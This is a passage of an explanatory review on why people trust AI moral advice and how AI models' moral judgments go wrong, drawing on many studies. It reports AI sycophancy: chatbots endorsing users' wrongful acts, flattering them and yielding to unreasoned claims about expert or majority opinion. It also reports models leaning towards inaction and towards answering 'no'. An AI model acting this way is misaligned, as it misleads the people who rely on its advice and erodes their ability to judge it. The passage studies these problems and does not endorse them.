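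Even a strong distrust of AI would protect people only if it led them to reject mainly bad advice. People who are generally reluctant to listen to machines reject good advice along with bad, and the cues that raise or lower trust in these studies have little to do with the quality of the advice. People most trust an advisor that rejects every sacrifice, even with 1,000 lives at stake. Myers and Everett worry that developers who want people to use their systems will notice this and build advisors that sound trustworthy but give worse advice.

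## What makes people see moral authority in an AI?

People who say they distrust AI on moral questions may still think highly of its moral advice, especially if they don't know that a machine wrote it. An AI can impress people by seeming intelligent, writing well, having no apparent stake in the outcome, agreeing with them or being pleasant to talk to, but none of these qualities makes its moral judgment better. Nearly all the evidence about these qualities consists of ratings, which measure what people think of an AI advisor but not how much its advice influences them.

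### From clever to good

When people meet a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger means them harm and is capable of it. Psychologists treat these as separate judgments of morality and competence, since a brilliant person can be dishonest. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, tested whether people keep the two judgments separate for machines, in nine studies with 3,895 people in the UK.

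In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had found the character's intelligence to be extremely high, and others that it was very low. Participants expected the more intelligent character to be more moral, whether it was the AI or the man. In another study, participants rated an unintelligent OmegaAI or Tom, then rated the same character again after reading that a scientific breakthrough had raised its intelligence to a superhuman level. The published estimates imply that OmegaAI's morality rating rose by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and Tom's by only about 0.2.

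Some of that rise could come from the low starting point, since a machine with very low intelligence might seem too stupid to be moral. But two pilot studies began with an AI comparable to current models, and people still expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent.

People could reasonably expect a smarter machine to know more about what they consider right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid hurting them. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. After the breakthrough, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.7 for OmegaAI, so participants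 expected a machine that was better at achieving its goals to have more moral goals too.

One of the three questions about motivation asked how fair and impartial the AI was. People might rate a machine as impartial because it has no friends to favour, so the average of the three may overstate how much they thought it cared.

In a study that compared high and low intelligence, people trusted the highly intelligent AI about as much as the human, but they rated humans higher on both moral competence and moral motivation. When the researchers asked directly how a leap in intelligence would change an AI, people expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

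### The orthogonality thesis

The idea that an intelligent AI will also be moral conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Stuart Armstrong set out in 2012 and 2013. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, because intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, which doesn't determine what the goal is. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A more intelligent version would make more of them, and might work out that human bodies contain usable raw material, but it would have no more reason to care about the humans. Armstrong gives the example of a chess computer, which wouldn't start feeding the hungry however good it became at chess.

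This rests on David Hume's argument that no set of facts about how the world is can establish how it ought to be. An AI could learn every fact about suffering, including that people think it is bad, without acquiring the goal of preventing it.

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI should become good. Their argument requires both that moral truths are facts an intelligent mind can discover and that nobody can fully grasp such a truth without being moved by it. Socrates held something like this when he argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with psychopaths who understand moral norms quite well and feel no pull to follow them. A defender can reply that such people don't fully grasp the norms, but then an AI could also be extremely capable without grasping them.

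The thesis allows for a link between intelligence and good behaviour in practice. More capable models do currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, which Myers and Everett attribute largely to developers' efforts at safety training. Judging a car's brakes by the power of its engine often works for a similar reason, because companies that build fast cars usually fit good brakes, but it fails when a company skimps on them. In the same way, people who judge an AI's morals by its intelligence will misjudge a capable model that has had no safety training, or whose safety training has been removed.

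Participants in these nine studies received no advice, so the studies can't show that an AI's apparent intelligence changes people's moral judgments. The AdviceAI experiment by Landes and colleagues suggests that apparent intelligence may not matter much, since the system's bad record didn't make its advice noticeably less persuasive.

### Good writing and good judgment

People can see how well a chatbot writes, but they rarely have an expert's assessment of its intelligence. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of students. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course whether each of ten acts was wrong, and why. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for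 each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions once, with a limit on length.

The researchers then showed the ten pairs of answers to 286 US adults without saying that a machine had written any of them. For each pair, participants chose the better answer on each of ten qualities or said they had no preference. On average, they picked GPT-4's answer as more intelligent in about three more pairs than they picked the student's. The margin was about two pairs for agreement with the answer and about one for the writer's virtue. The answers did not differ reliably on compassion, emotion or bias. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect, but their measure reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and they favoured it only modestly.

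Participants were mostly comparing explanations, since few people would defend an armed robbery. Both the student and GPT-4 condemned it. The student wrote that the man had taken a hard-working person's money "just to feed his addiction". GPT-4's answer sounds more like a textbook, with mentions of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and the cycle of addiction and harm.

When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified GPT-4's answer more than half the time. Around 70% said the answers differed in word choice, and a similar share mentioned length (GPT-4's were about a quarter longer). Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their higher quality. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the answers' apparent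 moral superiority to their style. The original experiment can't separate the effect of style from the effect of reasoning, because participants saw GPT-4's reasons only in GPT-4's own prose.

Professional advisors have not done much better than the students. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. People found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic.

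Dillion and colleagues (2025) used newer models and asked about morality more directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary people. In a second study, 900 people rated GPT-4o's and Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas from his column, The Ethicist. GPT-4o scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, and about the same on nuance.

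Meincke and colleagues note that some of those columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could already have seen Appiah's replies. To avoid this, their own study used columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, which should have reduced the difference in style. Even the academics and clergy on their panel chose GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of comparisons, though there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

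The raters had no answer key, so a high rating for "morally correct" shows only that the advice seemed correct to them. Hiding the source removes any prejudice against machines, but readers can still mistake fluency for insight. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such tests because The Ethicist's questions are so difficult.

ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to the trolley problem, sometimes supporting the sacrifice and sometimes opposing it. Krügel and colleagues describe its arguments as "well-phrased but not particularly deep", and they were well phrased on both sides. If there is a right answer, ChatGPT also argued fluently for the wrong one, so readers could not have used the quality of the writing to decide which advice to follow.

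An AI doesn't have to be eloquent for people to rate its moral competence highly. People who questioned Delphi, an AI trained to answer moral questions, gave it high ratings even though it didn't justify its answers. Nobody has clearly shown that eloquence changes moral judgments. ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma was about as persuasive without arguments as with them.

### Advice with no apparent motive

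A chatbot has no personal stake in the advice it gives the laptop seller, whereas a cousin might want to avoid upsetting the family or might want the laptop. The study of AIs as moral compliance checkers found that people notice this difference. Some philosophers have made a similar case for artificial moral advisors. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their case as a hope for advice free of emotion and personal prejudice.

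An AI advisor with nothing to gain can still have a point of view. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early AI system for medical ethics. A professional ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist scored how strongly four duties applied (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which response was right overall. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced these verdicts and applied it to new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A doctor who consulted MedEthEx would therefore get roughly one ethicist's judgment, but it would look like the output of an impartial machine.

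An AI that appears neutral could encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, as when a driver follows a satnav down a closed road. People often check advice by asking what the advisor stands to gain. If an AI seems to have nothing to gain, they may not look for other faults, such as training on a narrow set of values.

It is plausible that people defer to an AI because it seems neutral, but the evidence is thin. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, people did not find GPT-4's answers clearly less biased than the students', but they didn't know a machine had written them, so any reputation machines have for neutrality could not have affected their ratings. Liew and colleagues list perceived neutrality among the qualities that future studies should examine. An experiment could give everyone the same advice and tell some of them that the AI had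 learned its ethics from a single philosopher. If perceived neutrality matters, the people told this should change their judgments less. Automation bias also has limits, since people in the last AdviceAI experiment did not simply accept advice that cited fortune-telling squirrels.

### Verdicts that suit the reader

People also trust an AI more when its findings match what they already believe. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about an AI that looked for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank staff. In one story, it found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples, which fits liberal concerns. In another, it found that a judge was unusually likely to rule against companies in pollution cases,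 which fits conservative concerns. Participants said whether the person it had flagged should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment, and whether the AI was fair.

The first two experiments compared these answers with participants' general politics. In both, people were more willing to act on the AI's finding when it suited their politics. In the second, they also trusted it more and thought it fairer, but these effects were unclear in the first. Liu and Moore had expected the effect to be stronger among conservatives, but it was stronger among liberals, who outnumbered conservatives in every sample.

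The third experiment measured people's views on the particular issues. When the AI's finding suited liberal concerns about LGBTQ+ rights, people who supported those rights more strongly were more willing to suspend the person it had flagged and trusted the AI more. When the finding suited conservative concerns, support for LGBTQ+ rights made almost no difference to either. The effects were small. A difference of one standard deviation in support went with a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in willingness to suspend and about a tenth in trust. General attitudes to AI did not explain these differences.

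This may have less to do with AI than it seems. The AI only reported a statistical pattern, and readers had to decide whether the pattern was a moral problem. Someone could trust the AI's count of the judge's rulings but oppose an investigation because they saw nothing wrong with ruling against polluters. The effect on trust is harder to explain this way, but that effect was also less consistent. The experiments didn't include a human investigator who reported the same pattern, so people might have been just as selective about a colleague's report.

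The answers also give a rough idea of how far people will act on an AI's finding. Average agreement that the person should be investigated was about 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, average agreement that the person should be suspended until the investigation ended was 3.15, close to the middle of the scale. People seem to have accepted the AI's finding as a reason to investigate, but were less sure that it justified a penalty. The situations were hypothetical, and participants could agree without changing their views of discrimination or pollution.

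When an AI agrees with someone on one question, their view on that question changes little. But they may come to trust the AI more and carry that trust over to the next question, where its advice could be worse. A sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users they are right, would build this kind of trust quickly. Liu and Moore's experiments did not test whether trust carries over, because participants never received later advice from the same system on a question where they disagreed with it.

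### Lively and likeable machines

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* notes that people have long overestimated even very simple programs that behave a little like humans, and traces this observation to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

Liew and colleagues studied which impressions of a chatbot are associated with seeing it as moral. They surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all of them students, and 54% said they used chatbots for personal advice. Participants read about dilemmas that young adults might face, including conflicts between religious beliefs and personal choices, and imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for help. They then rated how human, lively, likeable, intelligent and moral such chatbots are, and how much these chatbots act on their own intentions.

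Students who found chatbots more likeable or more intelligent also rated them as more moral, even though they did not see them as more independent. Finding chatbots lively or human-like was linked to moral ratings only indirectly. Students who saw chatbots this way tended to think the chatbots had intentions of their own, and those who thought so also rated them as more moral. A friendly tone might therefore make advice seem sound even to someone who regards the chatbot as a mere program.

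This survey can't show what causes what. Someone who admires chatbots may rate them highly on every question, and respondents who already think a chatbot is moral may like it more for that reason. The individual links were small, and together they explained about 31% of the variation in perceived morality. The researchers also dropped two of the five questions about human-likeness because they fitted poorly with the rest. The dropped questions were about whether chatbots communicate in a human-like way and whether they do so "smoothly and elegantly", so the survey provides little evidence about the effect of fluent language.

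Experiments with robots give firmer evidence that manner matters. In work that Liew and colleagues review, people judged moral decisions by creepy robots less favourably than identical decisions by more appealing ones. They also cite research on artificial advisors in healthcare, which found that people were more willing to follow advice on difficult ethical decisions if they found the advisor likeable. This willingness is closer to influence than a rating of the advisor's morals is, but people can be willing to follow advice without changing their minds about what is right.

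An AI doesn't seem to need a humanlike body for people to see moral authority in it. People rated Delphi's moral competence highly both when it was presented as a humanlike robot and when it was presented as a web page. But those who thought it trustworthy were still hesitant about relying on such systems in future.

### Who sees moral authority in AI?

Zheng and colleagues found that religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other people do. This seems mainly to reflect a habit of asking everyone for moral advice, rather than a special regard for machines.

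The Malaysian survey measured more directly whether students see chatbots as moral, and found little sign of a link with religiosity. Religiosity narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor (p = 0.056), and adding it to the analysis along with general trust in AI raised the share of variation explained only from 30.6% to 30.9%. Half of the respondents called themselves moderately religious, and most were under 21, so the result may not hold for older or more devout people. It suggests that whether students see chatbots as moral depends more on their impressions of the chatbots than on their faith.

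The difficulty of the question may matter more than who is asking. In *A moral Turing test*, people showed a stronger preference for AI judgments in more complex scenarios, largely without realising that they were favouring an AI. This fits Tamura and colleagues' finding that difficulty is linked to changes of mind. A reader who is unsure about a complicated case is also less able to notice a mistake in the advice.

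## How do AI systems' moral judgments go wrong?

Trusting an AI too much does harm only when its judgment is flawed, and a moral judgment can be unusual without being flawed. A chatbot that tells the laptop seller to keep the promise may give promises more weight than the seller does, and decent people differ about how much weight they deserve. But if the chatbot recommends the online sale as soon as the seller rewords the question, its judgment is flawed whichever answer is right.

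An AI system also errs when it has false beliefs about what other people value, which surveys can check, or when its verdicts favour whoever is telling the story. Disagreeing with most people is not necessarily an error, because the majority may be mistaken. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The larger models mostly shared people's preference for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but updating a model did not necessarily bring its answers closer to human ones. The study measured how far the models differ from people, so it can't show which version judged better.

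Some apparent differences in moral judgment may not reflect a model's views. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments do not hold. Researchers need to check that a model's judgments are stable before asking whether they are good.

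### Saying no to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Both the models and the participants judged 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine collective-action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than the people in the collective-action problems, a difference of view that many would call an improvement.

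In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. This bias is a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that comes from acting. Some of it is defensible, since many philosophers think killing is worse than letting die. But the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain all of it.

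404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A model might therefore advise someone to stay in an unpleasant job that helps many people, but be much less likely to advise them to take one.

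Cheung and colleagues also found a yes–no bias, which is harder to defend. For example, someone might be on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. One could ask whether they should leave the call to help, or whether they should stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" means staying in the first case and leaving in the second. The models tended to answer "no" to both, so their advice depended on the wording. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

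A bias toward inaction and a bias toward the word "no" can lead to opposite answers. Asked whether to stay on the call, a model with the first bias should say "yes" and a model with the second should say "no". Both should say "no" when asked whether to leave, so researchers who ask only that question can't tell which bias produced the answer.

Both biases probably come from fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a model that predicts text into a polite chatbot. Cheung and colleagues found them in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without fine-tuning or in one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They made this comparison in only one family of models and did not test whether people follow the biased advice. In a separate study, though, people did move towards whichever of ChatGPT's contradictory trolley answers they read.

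### What a yes or no can hide

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A model might keep answering "no" because it favors the word itself, the option printed last, or rejecting whatever is proposed. Huang varied the wording, order and labels separately to find out which.

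The basic calculation uses a pair of opposite questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of a sacrifice, and "no" 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes the sacrifice. Both answers favour the sacrifice, so a consistent model would give them equally often.

- Pull of the wording = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5
- Underlying view = 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1

Both scores run from −1 to 1. This model leans slightly towards the sacrifice, but the wording affects its answers much more than that view does. A model that answered "no" to every question would score −1 for wording and 0 for its view.

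Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning mode off, scored −0.91 for wording when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the option's position. Huang could use fewer of this model's answers than planned, so the exact figure is uncertain.

GPT-5.6-Luna had a strong tendency to affirm whatever a question proposed, which an ordinary yes–no test would miss. The model scored 0.42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On the yes–no questions it scored only −0.08, which looks nearly unbiased, presumably because a tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancelled out the tendency to affirm.

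Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Reasoning before answering helped some of them and cut Sonnet 4.5's wording score by 0.70. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned as much as possible, but with reasoning off, the wording, order and labels all affected its answers.

These biases may matter less in ordinary conversation. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of the answers clearly chose one side, and the decisions closely matched the same models' answers on rating scales (a median correlation of 0.87). The yes–no results are therefore more worrying for a company that screens content using a model's one-word verdicts than for someone who reads a full reply. But Huang's models chose between two courses of action that the researcher had spelled out. Someone who types "Would it be wrong to sell the laptop?" is asking a yes–no question, so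 the biases may still affect the answer even if the chatbot replies in paragraphs.

### The same quarrel, told differently

A person who asks for advice also chooses how to tell the story. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 conflicts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. They had an AI rewrite each conflict in 11 ways, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to assign blame. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found that all of them preserved the original conflict.

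Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, because the models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged an identical story again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. These edits either retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon.

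Some changes of verdict were smaller than a reversal. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, so moving from "the other person" to "neither" counted as a change even though the narrator stayed blameless. A careful judge might also treat the two accounts differently, since people tend to leave things out when they describe their own quarrels. But the researchers kept the conflict the same, and the laptop seller would have reason to worry if asking on behalf of "a friend" changed the answer.

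The format of the request mattered even more. In a smaller sample of 1,200 stories, two structured sets of instructions produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. When the models were also asked to simply reply to the story, all three verdicts matched in only 35.7% of cases. Some of that disagreement may come from sorting the free replies into categories, because two human readers agreed on the category only about two-thirds of the time. The sample also contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so it probably had a larger share of close cases than the forum does.

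Small additions to the story also shifted blame. The models put more blame on narrators who mentioned that they had reacted this way before. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often led the models to blame the narrator more, so they did not simply agree with whatever narrators said about themselves.

### Giving way to experts and majorities

Users can also push back after hearing a verdict. Changing an answer is reasonable if the objection is good, so Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, pushed models towards both right and wrong answers. The nine models included GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model answered a two-option question, then saw it again with a claim, given without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one option.

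On factual questions, the models changed a wrong answer 40% of the time when the claim favoured the right one, and changed a right answer 32% of the time when the claim favoured the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure.

That conclusion is less secure than it seems, because the models scored only 50.3% on the moral questions before any pressure, and tossing a coin would score 50%. Their first answers therefore had almost no connection to the ones the benchmark counted as right. If the models did not distinguish those answers from the others, pressure towards them and pressure away from them would have the same effect. The models may be poor at ethics, or the benchmark may not have measured their moral judgment well.

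It is still worrying that merely mentioning the opinion of experts or a majority changed so many moral verdicts. The rate ranged from about 10% for a large Llama model to 68% for GPT-4o-mini when the pressure was towards the wrong answer. Models gave way more often when asked to reason first and less often when told to ignore outside opinion. Both effects held whether the pressure was towards the right or the wrong answer, so neither method made the models more selective about when to give way.

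### Getting other people's values wrong

An AI that advises on a family quarrel in Morocco needs some idea of what Moroccans think families owe each other. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Aliah Zewail and colleagues tested AI models for this kind of knowledge. They used survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer the same questions.

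The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia cared about these moral concerns, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Models from Meta and Google made similar errors. The errors persisted when researchers asked in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu, and when they used a different questionnaire covering 63 countries.

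These are factual errors, because the models were estimating other people's answers, not giving their own. The human figures are imperfect too. The main survey was online, so it may underrepresent people who are less educated or less connected to the rest of the world, even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The experiment did not test advice, and a model can misjudge a country's average while advising one of its citizens well. But a chatbot that underestimates how much loyalty matters to someone's relatives could recommend setting firm boundaries with them without warning that they will see this as a betrayal. The person asking may know better and can correct the chatbot, but someone from another country who asks how to treat a Moroccan colleague is less likely to notice the mistake.

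### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is the flaw with the best evidence of effects on users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. This figure seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since the human rate was zero for some questions and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero.

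On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 points higher, which would put it at about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, that was only about 885 of the 3,027 replies, so the 87% does not apply to all conversations. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that the pattern held when they also counted implicit approval.

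The researchers also used 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole? in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Reddit's users can be wrong about ethics, but the result held up when the researchers used judgments from paid online workers instead. On a third set of statements, about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

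Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how this affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts in which the forum had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI either to take the participant's side about as often as commercial chatbots do or not to take it.

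The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic replies than after the critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

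Repairing a conflict included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A warm tone made no difference to these effects, so they came from the approval itself. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

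They also trusted the flattering AI more. They rated its competence 6% to 8% higher than the critical version's and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more willing to consult it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Its approval had a stronger effect on people who thought it was objective.

The effects are clearest for the imagined conflicts, where there was a consensus that the writer was wrong. In the live conversations, the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The experiments also had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so the difference may have arisen because flattery made people more stubborn or because criticism made them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had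 considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

### Entrenching the user's own view

Sycophancy raises almost the opposite concern from people adopting a machine's values. If the laptop seller already wants the extra $100, a sycophantic chatbot will find reasons to take it, and if they want to keep the promise, it will praise their loyalty. Either way, the seller becomes more confident in the view they started with. Flattery can also strengthen what someone wants to do at the expense of values they already hold. A seller who cares about promises in general can still break this one after hearing that it doesn't really count.

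If this happened to everyone, people who start out with opposite views would end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made the decision either alone or after talking to an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for each person's leaning than against it, and also flattered them. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who talked to the AI than among those who decided alone.

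Of 249 researchers, 82.3% had wrongly predicted that the AI would push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the conversation and allowed for the flattery. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than deciding alone did. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that they like flattery only up to a point.

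The two sets of results can both be right. An AI that has the rules of an economic game can supply facts the player has missed, even while flattering them. In a quarrel, it usually has only one side's account, so it has less to add. The moral decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study gave much the same results as the study's other decisions, but the moral ones involved dividing money, and nobody had to admit to having hurt a friend. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' live-conversation experiment with an added group that talked to no AI would show whether flattery in a real quarrel is worse than no advice.

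### Have newer models improved?

Newer models have largely stopped showing the crudest forms of sycophancy, such as dropping a correct answer as soon as a user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-nano, and found a sycophancy rate of 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. It also found subtler sycophancy in Claude Haiku 4.5, which, when using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accepted the writer's slanted account of a conflict in five of only ten prompts where forum users had blamed the writer.

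Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether models side with both people in the same conflict. They gave ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1,000 conflicts, each told once by the person the forum had cleared and once by the person at fault. DeepSeek cleared both people in 43% of conflicts on its public website and in 82.3% through its API for software developers.

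A model can clear both people without contradicting itself. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. A model could reasonably excuse both, so the percentages probably overstate how often models contradict themselves. DeepSeek's result was also unusual. Overall, the models were more sycophantic on their public websites than through the developer connection, which most research uses, so that research may understate the sycophancy ordinary users see.

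*FIGS* (2026) tested eight of the most capable models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic and rarely cold. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic but also colder. The share of conversations that failed for coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra, from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company can therefore make its chatbot less sycophantic with a simple instruction, but the colder replies may put off users who want sympathy as well as advice.

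## Can people tell when an AI's values differ from their own?

The flaws in AI advice would do less harm if users noticed and allowed for them. Suppose the laptop seller's cousin sends a long message, copied from a chatbot, arguing that the uncle will soon get over it. The seller might notice the message's source (a machine wrote it), a difference in values (it treats promises more lightly than the seller does), or its influence (the seller had meant to keep the promise and now leans towards selling).

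People can know that a message comes from an AI without noticing that its values differ from theirs or that it has influenced them. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT knows the source, but this doesn't tell them how ChatGPT weighs promises against money. Someone can also see that a message takes promises lightly and not notice that it has changed their mind. Researchers sometimes treat evidence about one kind of detection as evidence about another. For example, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and infers that they were unaware of the chatbot's influence. But people can like a chatbot and still know that it is arguing with them.

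### Recognising a machine's answer

*A moral Turing test* measured how well people can tell an AI's judgments from a person's. The researchers asked 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models for a yes-or-no judgment and a short justification on each of 60 scenarios. Some were trivial, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, and others were moral dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. Another 230 people then read about 46 answers each, roughly half of them from an AI, and earned a small bonus each time they correctly identified the source.

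They were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who recognised 28% of the answers for certain and guessed the rest would also score 64%.

Participants relied heavily on style. They tended to think a person had written an answer if it was short, contained typos or used the first person, and that an AI had written it if it repeated the question's wording ("it is appropriate to...") or sounded like formal reasoning. For one group, the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add a few spelling mistakes. Accuracy fell, to below 60% for dilemmas like the footbridge case, but stayed above chance. These participants still took typos as a sign of a human author, even though the AI's answers now contained about as many as the human ones.

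The study came out in August 2026, but its data are from early 2024, and newer models are probably harder to spot. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems told to adopt a human personality convinced judges they were people more than half the time. Practice doesn't seem to help much. *TURING* (2026) found a learning effect of only 0.1% to 0.2% among people who judged whether an AI had written texts, while automated tools reached 88% accuracy.

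*A moral Turing test* found that people agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI, and interprets this as anti-AI bias. But the researchers did not randomly assign what people believed about who wrote each answer, so people may instead have taken their disagreement with an answer as a sign that an AI wrote it.

Someone could correctly recognise a machine's answer and still draw the wrong conclusion about its values. When the AI's answers had been shortened and misspelled, participants took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of a machine, which fits the common expectation that machines are utilitarian. But the models in this study approved of no more sacrifices than people did, and the newer one approved of fewer in dilemmas like the footbridge case.

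### Noticing a political slant

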